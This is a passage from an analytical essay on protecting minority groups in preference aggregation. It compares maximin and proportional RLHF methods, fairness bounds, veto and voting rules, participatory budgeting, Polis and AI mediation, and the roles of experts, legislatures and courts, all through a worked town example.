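The objective is therefore a total with a penalty for inequality, and the size of the penalty is fixed. In the town, it gives A about 675, B 692, C 664 and D 515, so B wins.

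The formula also implies a weight for each agent. An extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest agent and nothing if it goes to the richest. With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. The score therefore stays the same if the richest agent loses a few coins that nobody else gains, as long as that agent remains the richest. A designer who cares about such waste would want a smaller penalty for inequality.

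On this objective, the AI planner outscored a tax schedule based on a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by over 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. In the four-agent economy, it set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins. Transfers from the most skilled agent to the others were 46% larger than under the comparison taxes. The planner achieved this even though high earners learned to reduce their tax by moving income between years.

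Zheng and colleagues write that the results are not ready to use as real-world policy, and that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules. The planner also gives no group special protection. The equality score does not depend on who is poor, so it can improve while a particular group loses.

### Training a model for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced maximin to RLHF. The paper first showed how training one pooled reward model affects a small group. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the size of each group. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%. This is better evidence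 of majority dominance than the experiment by Gopinadh and colleagues, in which all the groups were the same size.

Their alternative has two stages. The first finds the groups with expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing who belongs together and updating the models that describe them:

1. Choose the number of groups, and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
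3. Retrain each model on the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the method had put everyone in the right group after the fourth round.

The second stage trains the language model to solve

maximise over π: the lowest E[r_u] among the groups u, minus β × KL(π, π₀)

where r_u is group u's reward and β is the price of drifting from the original model. At every step, the computer calculates each group's average reward under the current model, finds the lowest, and updates the model to raise it. When another group falls to the bottom, the updates start to favour that group.

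If this training were run on the town without the drift penalty, it would move towards a lottery with a 57% chance of B and a 43% chance of D. Each group would then average 6.71. This is better for the minority than the 6 that C guarantees them, but, as before, only on average.

Maximin can also misidentify the worst-off group, because comparisons do not determine absolute reward levels. Suppose the fitted scores for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and −1 for the majority and −2, 0, 1 and 3 for the minority. Maximin chooses C, where the lower of the two groups' scores is highest. Adding 5 to every minority score fits the comparisons equally well, but maximin then chooses A.

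The published algorithm compares the groups' average rewards directly, so its result can depend on this arbitrary starting point. Measuring each group's gain over the original model would avoid this, but the rule would then favour the group that has gained least, which may not be the worst-off group.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. In the data, 80% of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20% for short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the maximin version produced reviews that were positive and short. These preferences are compatible, but the town's groups have directly opposed interests.

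A larger test used three pairs of simulated groups and Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers to 50 questions beat the original model's.

| Pair and group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, larger group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1, smaller group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2, larger group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
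| 2, smaller group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3, larger group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3, smaller group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

("Larger" and "smaller" apply only to the 10:1 data.)

For the smaller groups, MaxMin-RLHF beats the model trained on 10:1 data by 10 to 15 points. But Chakraborty and colleagues trained its reward models on equal numbers of users from each group, so this comparison combines the effects of maximin and better-balanced data. Against the model trained on equal groups, the advantage is 8 points in the first pair and 2 to 3 in the others. With only 50 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test does not establish how much maximin contributes.

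### Minorities too small to measure

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the minority's results came close to the majority's. This is a serious limitation because the method is meant to protect small groups.

The difficulty is estimating what the group wants. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 20% minority supplies 2,000 and a 1% minority supplies 100. Estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the estimate for the 1% group is about 4.5 times as uncertain. Training then prioritizes a reward that may not reflect what the group wants.

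SharedRep-RLHF reduces the amount that engineers have to learn from each group. It assumes that everyone's preferences combine a small number of common traits, such as a liking for correct or concise answers, and that groups differ in how much weight they give each trait:

θ_u = B × w_u

Here θ_u is the full list of weights that defines group u's reward, B describes the common traits, and w_u measures how much each trait matters to that group. Engineers fit B to everyone's comparisons. If 768 numbers describe each answer and there are two traits, a group's own comparisons have to determine two weights instead of 768.

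Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset and not on the size of the group. This seems too optimistic because, taken literally, the bound would guarantee accurate rewards for a group that had supplied no comparisons, even though the data would reveal nothing about that group's w_u. The weaker claim that shared traits reduce the data each group needs is plausible.

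They tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. The table gives the minority's average score. The last row is for maximin training with access to the true rewards.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
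| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better for the smallest minorities in both tasks. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better for minorities of 15% and 20%, although Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that SharedRep-RLHF wins in almost all experiments. This is probably because common traits help a group with little data but restrict one that has enough to train its own model. MaxMin-RLHF also scored higher in mathematics with a 1% minority than with a 5% one. Sample size cannot explain that, so results may vary a lot between training runs.

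The test conditions favoured SharedRep-RLHF because both groups valued short answers in the review task and correct answers in the mathematics task. When groups have no traits in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF, so it would offer little help in a town whose groups rank every policy in opposite orders.

A simpler remedy is to collect more comparisons from the minority. In a pooled reward model, this would also give the minority more influence. Under maximin, a group's influence depends on its reward rather than its share of the data, so engineers can oversample a small group to measure its preferences better without giving it more influence.

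### Whether a tiny group can override everyone

Maximin ignores how many people are affected, so one person can outweigh thousands. For example, Bertsimas and colleagues describe a computer network with a line of connected links, where some users need only one link and others need all of them. Suppose there are 99 links, each with a capacity of 1. Ninety-nine users each need a different link, and one long-distance user needs every link. Whatever speed the long-distance user receives, each of the others loses the same amount.

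| α | Long-distance user | Each other user | Total speed | Loss of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0% |
| 1 (Nash) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 98.0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 90.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 71.1 | 28% |
| No limit (maximin) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 49% |

Maximin halves the speed of 99 people to bring one person up to the same level. The utilitarian rule cuts that person off entirely.

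A defender of maximin can reply that the rule gives priority to need, and that a small group has no power under it once it stops being the worst off. In the town, maximin chooses C over D because D would leave the majority with only 5. More generally, nobody under the chosen policy gets less than the worst-off person would have got under any alternative. The 99 users may complain about having half the speed, but without maximin the other user could have none.

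This reply is strongest when a basic necessity is at stake, and much weaker for small differences among people who are all doing well. If a fifth policy gave each majority resident 1,000 and each minority resident 5.9, maximin would still choose C, because C gives each minority resident 0.1 more.

A designer can give priority to the worst-off without making it absolute by choosing a moderate α. In the town, that fifth policy ranks above C for every α below about 17. A shortfall penalty or a floor is another option, since neither favours the group once it has enough.

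The objection matters more in practice when an algorithm defines the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues' method requires engineers to choose the number of clusters. As that number rises, the smallest cluster shrinks and its reward becomes harder to estimate, so the group that appears worst off may just be the one with the largest estimation error. A few users could also report extreme preferences to form their own cluster. A minimum cluster size would reduce both risks, but it would exclude some very small groups with a genuine claim to priority. It is safer to give absolute priority only to groups that people have identified and whose claim they have justified.

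### Choosing the level of protection

Designers should compare different levels of a floor or weight before choosing one. They can solve the problem repeatedly, raising the floor a little each time, and plot the majority's result against the minority's. The resulting trade-off curve shows where protecting the minority lowers the majority's result only slightly, where it lowers it a lot, and which combinations of results no policy can achieve.

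In the town, moving from A to B takes 160 from the majority as a whole and gives 80 to the minority, so the majority loses 2 units for each unit the minority gains. Moving from B to C takes 80 and gives 20, a loss of 4 for each unit gained. Somebody who would accept a loss of 2 per unit but not 4 should choose a floor of 5. If the town allows lotteries, it can skip C and move gradually from B towards D at a loss of 3 per unit, which might make a higher floor worthwhile.

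The multiplier λ carries the same information. A λ of 0.75 means taking 0.75 from each majority resident to give 1 to each minority resident. Across the town, that is 60 taken for every 20 given. People can judge this trade-off more easily than an abstract weight. Designers who start with a floor can check whether the resulting λ is acceptable, and those who start with a weight can check what minimum it produces. In RLHF, λ compares two reward scales, so its value means little until engineers have calibrated both.

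When designers cannot calculate the whole curve, worst-case bounds give a rough idea of the possible cost. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the price of fairness as the share of total welfare that a fair rule gives up:

(highest possible total − total under the fair rule) / highest possible total

In the town, A has the highest total, 820. The Nash product selects B, whose total of 740 is 9.8% lower than A's. Maximin selects C, whose total is 17.1% lower than A's.

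For n people, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the price cannot exceed

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the Nash product

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin

| People | Highest price, Nash product | Highest price, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |

For every n, some problems reach the maximin limit. The Nash limit is exact only when √n is a whole number, and *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives exact limits for other cases. The table supports part of the objection to maximin, because the possible loss approaches 100% as the number of people grows. But the limits describe worst cases, and for the town's 100 residents the maximin limit of 96.1% is far above the actual loss of 17.1%.

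The bounds rest on two main assumptions. The first is that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. Suppose two people can choose only among payments of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01). Maximin selects the last, which gives up 98% of the total, far more than the 11.1% in the table. If they can toss a coin between the first two, each expects 0.5 and none of the total is lost. The theorem therefore does not cover a town that must adopt one of four fixed policies, but a town that allows lotteries over policies can satisfy this condition.

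The second assumption is that everybody could reach the same maximum if the system served only them. In the town, the maximum is 10 for the majority and 9 for the minority. The 2012 paper extends the bounds to unequal maxima. If each group is treated as one person and lotteries are allowed, the unequal maxima raise the limit for maximin from 11.1% to 14.4%. The actual loss is 4.1%, because the fair lottery gives the two groups a total of 13.43 out of a possible 14.

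The price of fairness also measures the loss in total welfare, not in votes. A hybrid objective gives up votes, so designers need to calculate that loss separately. In the town, any policy other than A would lose to A by 80 votes to 20, whether its price of fairness is 9.8% or 29.3%.

Bertsimas and colleagues began with air traffic, where bad weather forces the US Federal Aviation Administration to reassign landing slots. Researchers had designed many schedules to minimise the total cost of delays, but most went unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that managers choose α from past data or from worst-case bounds, and they recommend the bounds where conditions vary and the parties have strongly competing interests. The manager then keeps the same α for later decisions. A town could also set a floor or a weight once,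 so that nobody can reopen the level of protection each time they dislike the result.

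## Protecting minorities in how votes are counted

Floors, penalties and welfare functions all require measuring how well the minority is doing. Designers can avoid this by keeping votes as the only goal and changing the aggregation rule, which they need anyway to turn many people's preferences into one choice. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the training objectives of AI systems as implicit aggregation rules, which engineers often adopt without examining the values built into them.

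If 80 of a town's 100 residents vote together, majority rule gives them complete control. Other rules give the remaining 20 a veto, a share of the influence, or as much say as the larger group. Some AI systems are designed to write a proposal that both groups can accept.

### Supermajorities

Suppose the town can replace its current policy only if 85 residents vote for the new one.

| Policy in force | Most votes for any replacement | Result | Minority gets |
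|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | A stays | 1 |
| B | 80 | B stays | 5 |
| C | 80 | C stays | 6 |
| D | 80 | D stays | 9 |

Neither group has the 85 votes needed to change the policy, and the two never want the same change, so the policy in force always survives. The 85% rule therefore helps the minority only if that policy already treats it well. The rule stops the majority from replacing C with A, but it also keeps A in place if the town already has it.

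The town could instead name a fallback policy that applies whenever no policy reaches 85 votes. With C as the fallback, the minority gets 6 even if the town's previous policy was A, but choosing the fallback amounts to choosing a floor.

A veto can also start a negotiation. If C is in force, moving to B would raise the majority's total by 80 and lower the minority's by 20. If each majority resident then gave up 0.5, each minority resident could receive 2 more. Each majority resident would end up with 7.5 and each minority resident with 7, so all 100 residents would vote for B with the transfer. If A is in force, no such deal is possible because every other policy has a smaller total to share.

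Under an 85% threshold, a group of 16 among 100 voters can also block any proposal, but it would lose that power entirely if it had one fewer member.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving groups veto power that increases with their size. Each person ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The rule returns a list of the options that have society's consent, which could be all of them or none. One option is then chosen from the list in a later decision.

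Under their "disapproval veto core", a group S in a population of n can block an option c if nobody in S finds c acceptable and

share of options that everyone in S prefers to c > 1 − |S|/n

To remove a policy, a group of 20 in a town of 100 must prefer more than 80% of the options to it. If the list had 100 policies, the group could remove the 19 it likes least, whatever the other 80 residents preferred.

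This rule can allow an option c that hardly anyone accepts, if the people who reject it have too little in common to form a blocking group. The "approval-weighted veto core" corrects this by replacing |S|/n, the share of the population in group S, with |S| divided by the number of people who accept c. Every option on its list has the approval of at least half the population. The table shows the share of options that a united group can be sure of blocking.

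| Group size out of 100 | 85% approval rule | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 15 | 0% | 15% | 17.6% |
| 16 | 100% | 16% | 19.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 20% | 25% |
| 40 | 100% | 40% | 66.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Dong and colleagues cite a 1981 proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that no rule can give groups more than proportional veto power and always leave at least one option. The approval-weighted rule gives groups that extra power, so it will sometimes return an empty list, and the town would again need a fallback.

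Neither version blocks A in the town, because the minority prefers three of the four policies (75%) to A, and the two rules require more than 80% and more than 75%. If the town had 21 minority and 79 majority residents, the approval-weighted rule would block A.

The result also depends on who writes the list. If someone adds two policies that the minority prefers to A, the minority now prefers five out of six to A, or 83%, and can block A under either rule. If the majority then adds one policy that is even worse for the minority than A, the share drops to 71% and the minority can no longer block A. A rule that considered every possible division of the money would be harder to manipulate this way. The definitions cover that case, but Dong and colleagues say that computing the full set of acceptable options remains an open problem.

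Dong and colleagues propose another filter, the disapproval Smith set, to remove options when clearly better ones exist. If everyone approves of some options, it removes all the others. If the town's residents accept anything that pays them at least 5, the filter leaves B, C and D, and the majority then chooses B. This works only if people honestly report which options they accept. If every majority resident claimed to accept only A, no policy would have unanimous approval and A would be the only one left. Dong and colleagues assume honest answers and leave strategic ones to future work.

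The rules were tested on five sets of data. A simple rule that accepts any option with at least 50% approval allowed some options that a proportional veto would have blocked. This happened in 50 of 319 cases where people judged AI answers to ethical prompts and in 37 of 60 cases based on a survey about who should receive donated kidneys, but in none of nine political surveys and none of 60 cases based on the Moral Machine. The disapproval veto core excludes such options by definition. However, in 52 of the 319 ethical prompt cases and all 60 kidney cases, it allowed options that fewer than half the people approved of. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems in all five sets of data.

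These counts show that majority approval often conflicts with a proportional veto in some kinds of decision. They don't show how much harm the outvoted groups would have suffered, because the test uses only rankings and approvals.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

A voting rule can also give a group influence over the result in proportion to its share of the population. If the town must run one policy at a time, it can do this with a lottery. Each month it picks a resident at random and adopts that person's favourite policy, so A has an 80% chance of being chosen and D has a 20% chance.

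| Lottery | Majority's average | Minority's average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% D | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| 55% A, 45% B | 9.1 | 2.8 |

The proportional lottery is wasteful because mixing A with B in the right proportions makes both groups better off on average. For every 1% of chance moved from A to D, each majority resident loses 0.05 and each minority resident gains 0.08, so a majority resident loses 0.63 for each unit a minority resident gains. Moving that chance from A to B reduces the loss to 0.5 per unit. But B is nobody's favourite, so a rule based only on favourites never selects it.

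Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, adapt proportional influence to the comparisons that RLHF relies on. They want a rule to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** ranking an option higher never lowers its chance.
- **Pareto efficiency:** the rule favours an option that everyone prefers to another.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each option's chance is at least α times the share of people who like it best, for some α above zero.
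- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a formula based on a group's size limits how much chance the group can win for its favourite by misreporting.

RLHF fails the last two conditions. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a majority comparison. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, both methods always give that answer. Picking a person at random meets all four conditions. It passes the efficiency test despite the waste in the table because the test compares single options, and none of the town's policies is better for everyone than another.

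Engineers can't reproduce the random pick from pairwise comparisons, because populations with different favourites can produce the same comparison results. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every comparison splits evenly, and Y is nobody's favourite. If the two halves instead rank the answers Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, every comparison still splits evenly, but Y is now half the population's favourite.

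Kim and colleagues therefore work with an upper limit on each share. Anyone whose favourite is option i will choose it in every comparison, so the share of such people cannot exceed i's worst result:

u_i = the lowest P(i over j), among all other options j

The rule chooses each option with probability proportional to its limit, u_i / Σu. In the town, A's limit is 80%, its worst result against any rival, and B, C and D each have a limit of 20%. The limits add up to 140%, so A has a 57% chance of being chosen and the others have 14% each. On average, the majority receives 8.57 and the minority 3.43.

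The minority does better than under the random pick, but only because B and C take some of A's chance. The chance of the minority's favourite, D, falls from 20% to 14%. If minority residents falsely ranked A second, B and C would lose every comparison with A and drop out. D's chance would return to 20%, but the minority's average payment would fall to 2.6, so a condition based only on favourites is a poor guide to how well a group does. The rule is also still wasteful, because a lottery with a 39% chance of A and a 61% chance of B would pay the minority the same amount and raise the majority's payment to 8.79.

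No rule can always choose an option that beats every other by a majority and also give each group's favourite some chance. Kim and colleagues add a setting, β, that trades one aim against the other:

chance of i ∝ u_i × exp(β × u_i)

| β | Chance of A | Majority's average | Minority's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 8.57 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 71% | 9.03 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 96% | 9.88 | 1.20 |
| No limit | 100% | 10 | 1 |

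One test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but at least one group's favourite had no chance of selection. With β at zero, the win rate fell to 60%, but the worst-served group's favourite received 49% of its proportional share.

The results for language models were weaker. On questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group received 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model directly on comparisons. On general instructions, simulated users were divided into groups in two ways. The worst-served group received 50% of its share under the first division, compared with 38% under DPO, and 14% under the second, compared with 13%. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because no method that relies on comparisons can guarantee every group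 more than 2/M of its share when there are M options, or a fifth when there are ten.

### Dividing a budget

When people vote on something that can be divided, such as a budget, they can have proportional influence without a lottery. Many cities let residents vote on small public projects, and the usual method funds the most popular ones until the money runs out. Under a newer method called equal shares, each voter controls an equal part of the budget, and a project is funded if its supporters can pay for it together.

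Suppose the town has a budget of 100. The majority supports five projects, the minority supports a sixth, and each project costs 20. The usual method funds all five majority projects and leaves nothing for the minority. If the budget is instead divided equally among residents, each controls 1, so the majority can pay for four of its projects and the minority can pay for its own.

In 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau used the method of equal shares to decide how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs. Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that 1,703 people voted, each dividing ten points among at least three of the 33 projects.

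| | Equal shares | Usual method, same votes |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 17 | 7 |
| Citizens whose preferences the result satisfied | 75% | 50% |

Equal shares dropped the third and sixth most popular projects, which were expensive, and funded 12 cheaper ones instead. Five districts got more projects than under the usual method. Big infrastructure projects tend to lose, and Pournaras suggests splitting them into stages that voters can fund over several years.

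After the vote, more people preferred equal shares and considered it fair than before. That finding is less secure, because 3,593 people answered the survey before the vote and only 808 afterwards, and because Pournaras advocates the method. The comparison of funded projects is more reliable, since it applies two rules to the same ballots, although people might have voted differently under the usual method. The figures cover voters as a whole and districts, so they don't show how ethnic or other minorities fared. Equal shares also can't settle the town's choice among A, B, C and D, because a policy can't be divided into shares as a budget can.

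### Agreement across groups

Another approach is to favour proposals that every group supports, whatever its size. Polis, an open-source platform from the Computational Democracy Project, does this for public consultations. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, and the software sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project used Polis to gather principles for a language model.

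The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes a score that aims to counter the tyranny of the majority. For each group g, Polis estimates the probability that a random member agrees with a statement:

p_g = (number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2)

The additions make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. As with the Nash product, strong support in one group cannot make up for almost none in another.

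Suppose opinions in the town are less uniform than usual, and residents vote on whether A and B are acceptable.

| | Majority who agree | Minority who agree | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 | 77/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| B | 52 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 67 | 53/82 × 16/22 = 0.47 |

A has more supporters, but B has the higher score. This method doesn't require the minority to have legal status, because the software identifies groups from the votes.

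The score depends on how the software draws the groups. If it divided the 80 majority residents into four groups of 20 with similar opinions, B's score would fall to 0.12 and A's to 0.09, so B would barely stay ahead. Very small groups also have less power to block an option, because the estimated agreement is 0.2 when none of three members agree, compared with 0.05 when none of 20 do.

Cross-group agreement protects a minority from proposals it rejects but doesn't help it win anything the majority rejects. If majority residents accepted only policies that gave them at least 7 and minority residents accepted any that gave them at least 5, D would score 0.01, below A's 0.04. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a study of Polis and the organisation behind it, argues that technologists who promise to save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. This score rests on the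 idea that a good proposal is one no group strongly opposes. A minority that needs something costly or unpopular may do better with an enforceable right.

### AI mediation

All these rules choose from proposals that already exist. An AI mediator can write new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works with small groups, usually of five people, who discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

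1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, using that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, and participants rank the leading drafts themselves.
5. Participants write critiques of the winner, and the system drafts and ranks revised statements.
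6. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The second model, unlike a pooled reward model, keeps each person's preferences separate until the count. The counting rule also prevents near-copies of one draft from splitting the vote. But it gives each person an equal vote, so if the drafts were the town's four policies, A would still win. Any protection for the minority has to come from better drafts and the critiques.

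Tessler and colleagues measured how much dissenters influenced the group statements. They converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers and placed each on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated what mixture of the majority's and minority's positions best matched each group statement. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its weight in the mixture was 0.29 for the first statements and 0.36 for the revised ones, so critiques moved the text towards the minority. Participants preferred the revised statement in 64% to 68% of cases across three sets of groups.

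The participants themselves moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved because the system had shown them more majority-leaning statements. People may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a minority can have extra weight in the wording and still lose supporters. The measure is rough, since positions on the line explained only 41% of the variation in the views participants reported on a rating scale.

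In a separate test, groups preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with brief training and a cash incentive, not professionals, and their statements did not go through a round of critiques. Outside raters thought the AI statements captured the majority's view better but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements included the minority's view, so there is little evidence that the AI was fairer to dissenters than a human mediator.

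A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), suggests how to build fairness into each part of the system.

| Part | 2024 system | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Avoids identical drafts | Make the range of drafts reflect the range of opinions in the group |
| Predicting rankings | Makes one best guess for each person | Aim for equal accuracy for everyone, allow for uncertainty, and let people see and correct their predicted rankings |
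| Counting | Gives every person equal weight | Allow designers to choose a rule that amplifies minority voices |

Letting people correct their predicted rankings seems the most useful of these for a minority. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and an equal vote does little to help them if the system predicts their rankings wrongly. Amplifying minority voices is easy to program, and an earlier version of the system could already use maximin.

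Tessler and colleagues also warn that participants might misrepresent their opinions to shift the result, and that statements for very large groups could become short and bland. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further rounds. This could disadvantage a minority whose members are spread across the tables. If 200 of the 1,000 people belonged to the minority and the organisers spread them evenly, they would be outnumbered eight to two at every table. If a table's statement left out those two people's view, it would not reach the next round. If the same 200 people sat together, 20 of the 100 statements would carry their view forward. The 2024 experiments had at most five people in a discussion, so they don't show how either arrangement would work.

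## Who should choose the constraints

A constraint gives somebody back the choice of values that Koster and colleagues had left to the voters.

Suppose the town votes on a floor before it votes on a policy, and every resident knows which group they belong to. The 80 majority residents want a floor of 1, because it keeps A on the list, and they win. If the 20 minority residents choose the floor alone, they pick a number from 7 to 9, which leaves only D. An outsider might choose 5 or 6, but would have to explain why the residents should accept it. So a majority that chooses the floor may leave the minority unprotected, and anyone else who chooses it needs a source of authority other than a majority vote.

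### Developers and agencies

The best argument for leaving the choice to experts is that someone has to turn a principle into numbers. A council can declare that nobody should be destitute, but a computer can't apply that principle without a payment level, a scale and a margin for error. In the town, raising the floor from 5 to 5.5 to allow for bad estimates changed the winning policy from B to C. Few voters will want to debate such margins. A public agency also has some authority that a company lacks, because a law sets its goals and elected politicians can overrule it.

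The danger is that a technical setting can decide a political question without anyone noticing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose that people vote on the objective and leave an AI system to find a policy that achieves it. They illustrate this with a game in which players pick apples and a planner sets taxes to maximise

η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the worst-off player)

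Here η is a number from 0 to 1, set to the average of the players' selfishness. The town could instead ask its residents to choose η, with payments in place of apples. The effect of setting η to 0.5 depends on whether the programmer uses the town's total payment or its average payment, so it may not be the even compromise it sounds like.

| First term of the formula | C wins | B wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
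| Total payment | η below 0.016 | 0.016 to 0.048 | above 0.048 |
| Average payment | η below 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.833 | above 0.833 |

At 0.5, using the total leads to A and using the average leads to C. A total over 100 people is so much larger than one person's payment that the worst-off resident hardly affects the score. Zhang and colleagues also let the designer's preferences enter the voting formula, which they say could express "moral objectivity" or other biases. They present no experimental results.

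Experts can reduce this danger by showing residents which policy each setting produces before anyone votes. This ability makes them well suited to working out the numbers once someone else has decided what the group is owed, but it gives them no particular claim to make that decision.

### Elected legislatures

*The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) argues that elected legislatures should settle disagreements about rights. Waldron, a legal philosopher, opposes "strong" judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a law because it violates rights. He sees no good reason to think that courts protect rights better than legislatures do, since precedent and the wording of old texts distract judges. He also considers strong review undemocratic because judges settle their own disagreements by majority vote, so moving a decision to a court keeps majority rule but limits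 the vote to a few unelected people.

Waldron points to Britain in the 1960s, when Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual conduct between consenting adults and abolished capital punishment. No court forced it to. He takes these reforms as evidence against the common belief that majorities will not uphold minority rights.

Waldron's argument applies only where elections and courts work reasonably well, most people are committed to individual and minority rights, and they disagree in good faith about what those rights are. The town's residents care only about their own payments, so they don't meet the last condition. The town is therefore not a counterexample to his argument, even though its majority would vote for A every time.

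Real voters are less selfish than that, but it still matters whether a decision requires people to give something up. Most of the MPs who legalised homosexual conduct gave up nothing by doing so. When a legislature divides money, however, all the money the minority gets may come from the people most legislators represent. Waldron's examples are therefore better evidence about personal freedoms than about floors on payments.

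Zhang and colleagues do not require their vote on objectives to follow majority rule, which they suggest could address the tyranny of the majority. Suppose the 80 majority residents answer that η should be 1 and the 20 minority residents answer 0. Majority rule gives 1, and the town gets A. Averaging the answers gives 0.8, which leads to B if the formula uses average payments but still leads to A if it uses total payments. Unlike in the model of Feffer and colleagues, the majority cannot exaggerate to cancel the minority's influence, because no answer above 1 is allowed.

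### Courts and entrenched rights

In *Freedom's Law* (1996), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that majority decisions have democratic authority only when political institutions treat every member of the community with equal concern and respect. On this view, a court that blocks policy A may be enforcing a condition for the vote's democratic authority.

But people disagree about what equal concern requires. Someone still has to decide whether it means a floor of 5 or 6, and a panel of judges would decide by voting. Waldron quotes Dworkin's admission that the justices' insight into such questions "is not spectacularly special". A defender of Dworkin can reply that, unlike the 80 voters, judges at least do not gain personally from policy A.

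A narrower argument is that courts should repair politics instead of choosing values. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court said that it would usually defer to legislatures on economic matters, but a footnote suggested that courts might need to look more closely when prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" stops ordinary politics from protecting them. John Hart Ely developed this into a theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). Minorities normally protect themselves by forming coalitions, since a party that ignores a group today may need its votes tomorrow. If prejudice keeps everyone else from allying with a group, the group loses that protection, and Ely thought courts should then step in.

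Critics reply that courts cannot identify such groups without making value judgments. Burglars, for example, lose every vote about burglary, but few people think they deserve a guaranteed minimum. Laurence Tribe (1980) argued that deciding which losses result from prejudice requires the kind of moral judgment that Ely wanted judges to avoid. Bruce Ackerman (1985) added that small, close-knit minorities often organise well, while scattered groups such as the poor may need more help. Judges still have less to decide under Ely's approach than under Dworkin's, because they can look for evidence that a group is shut out of politics without calculating what each member should receive.

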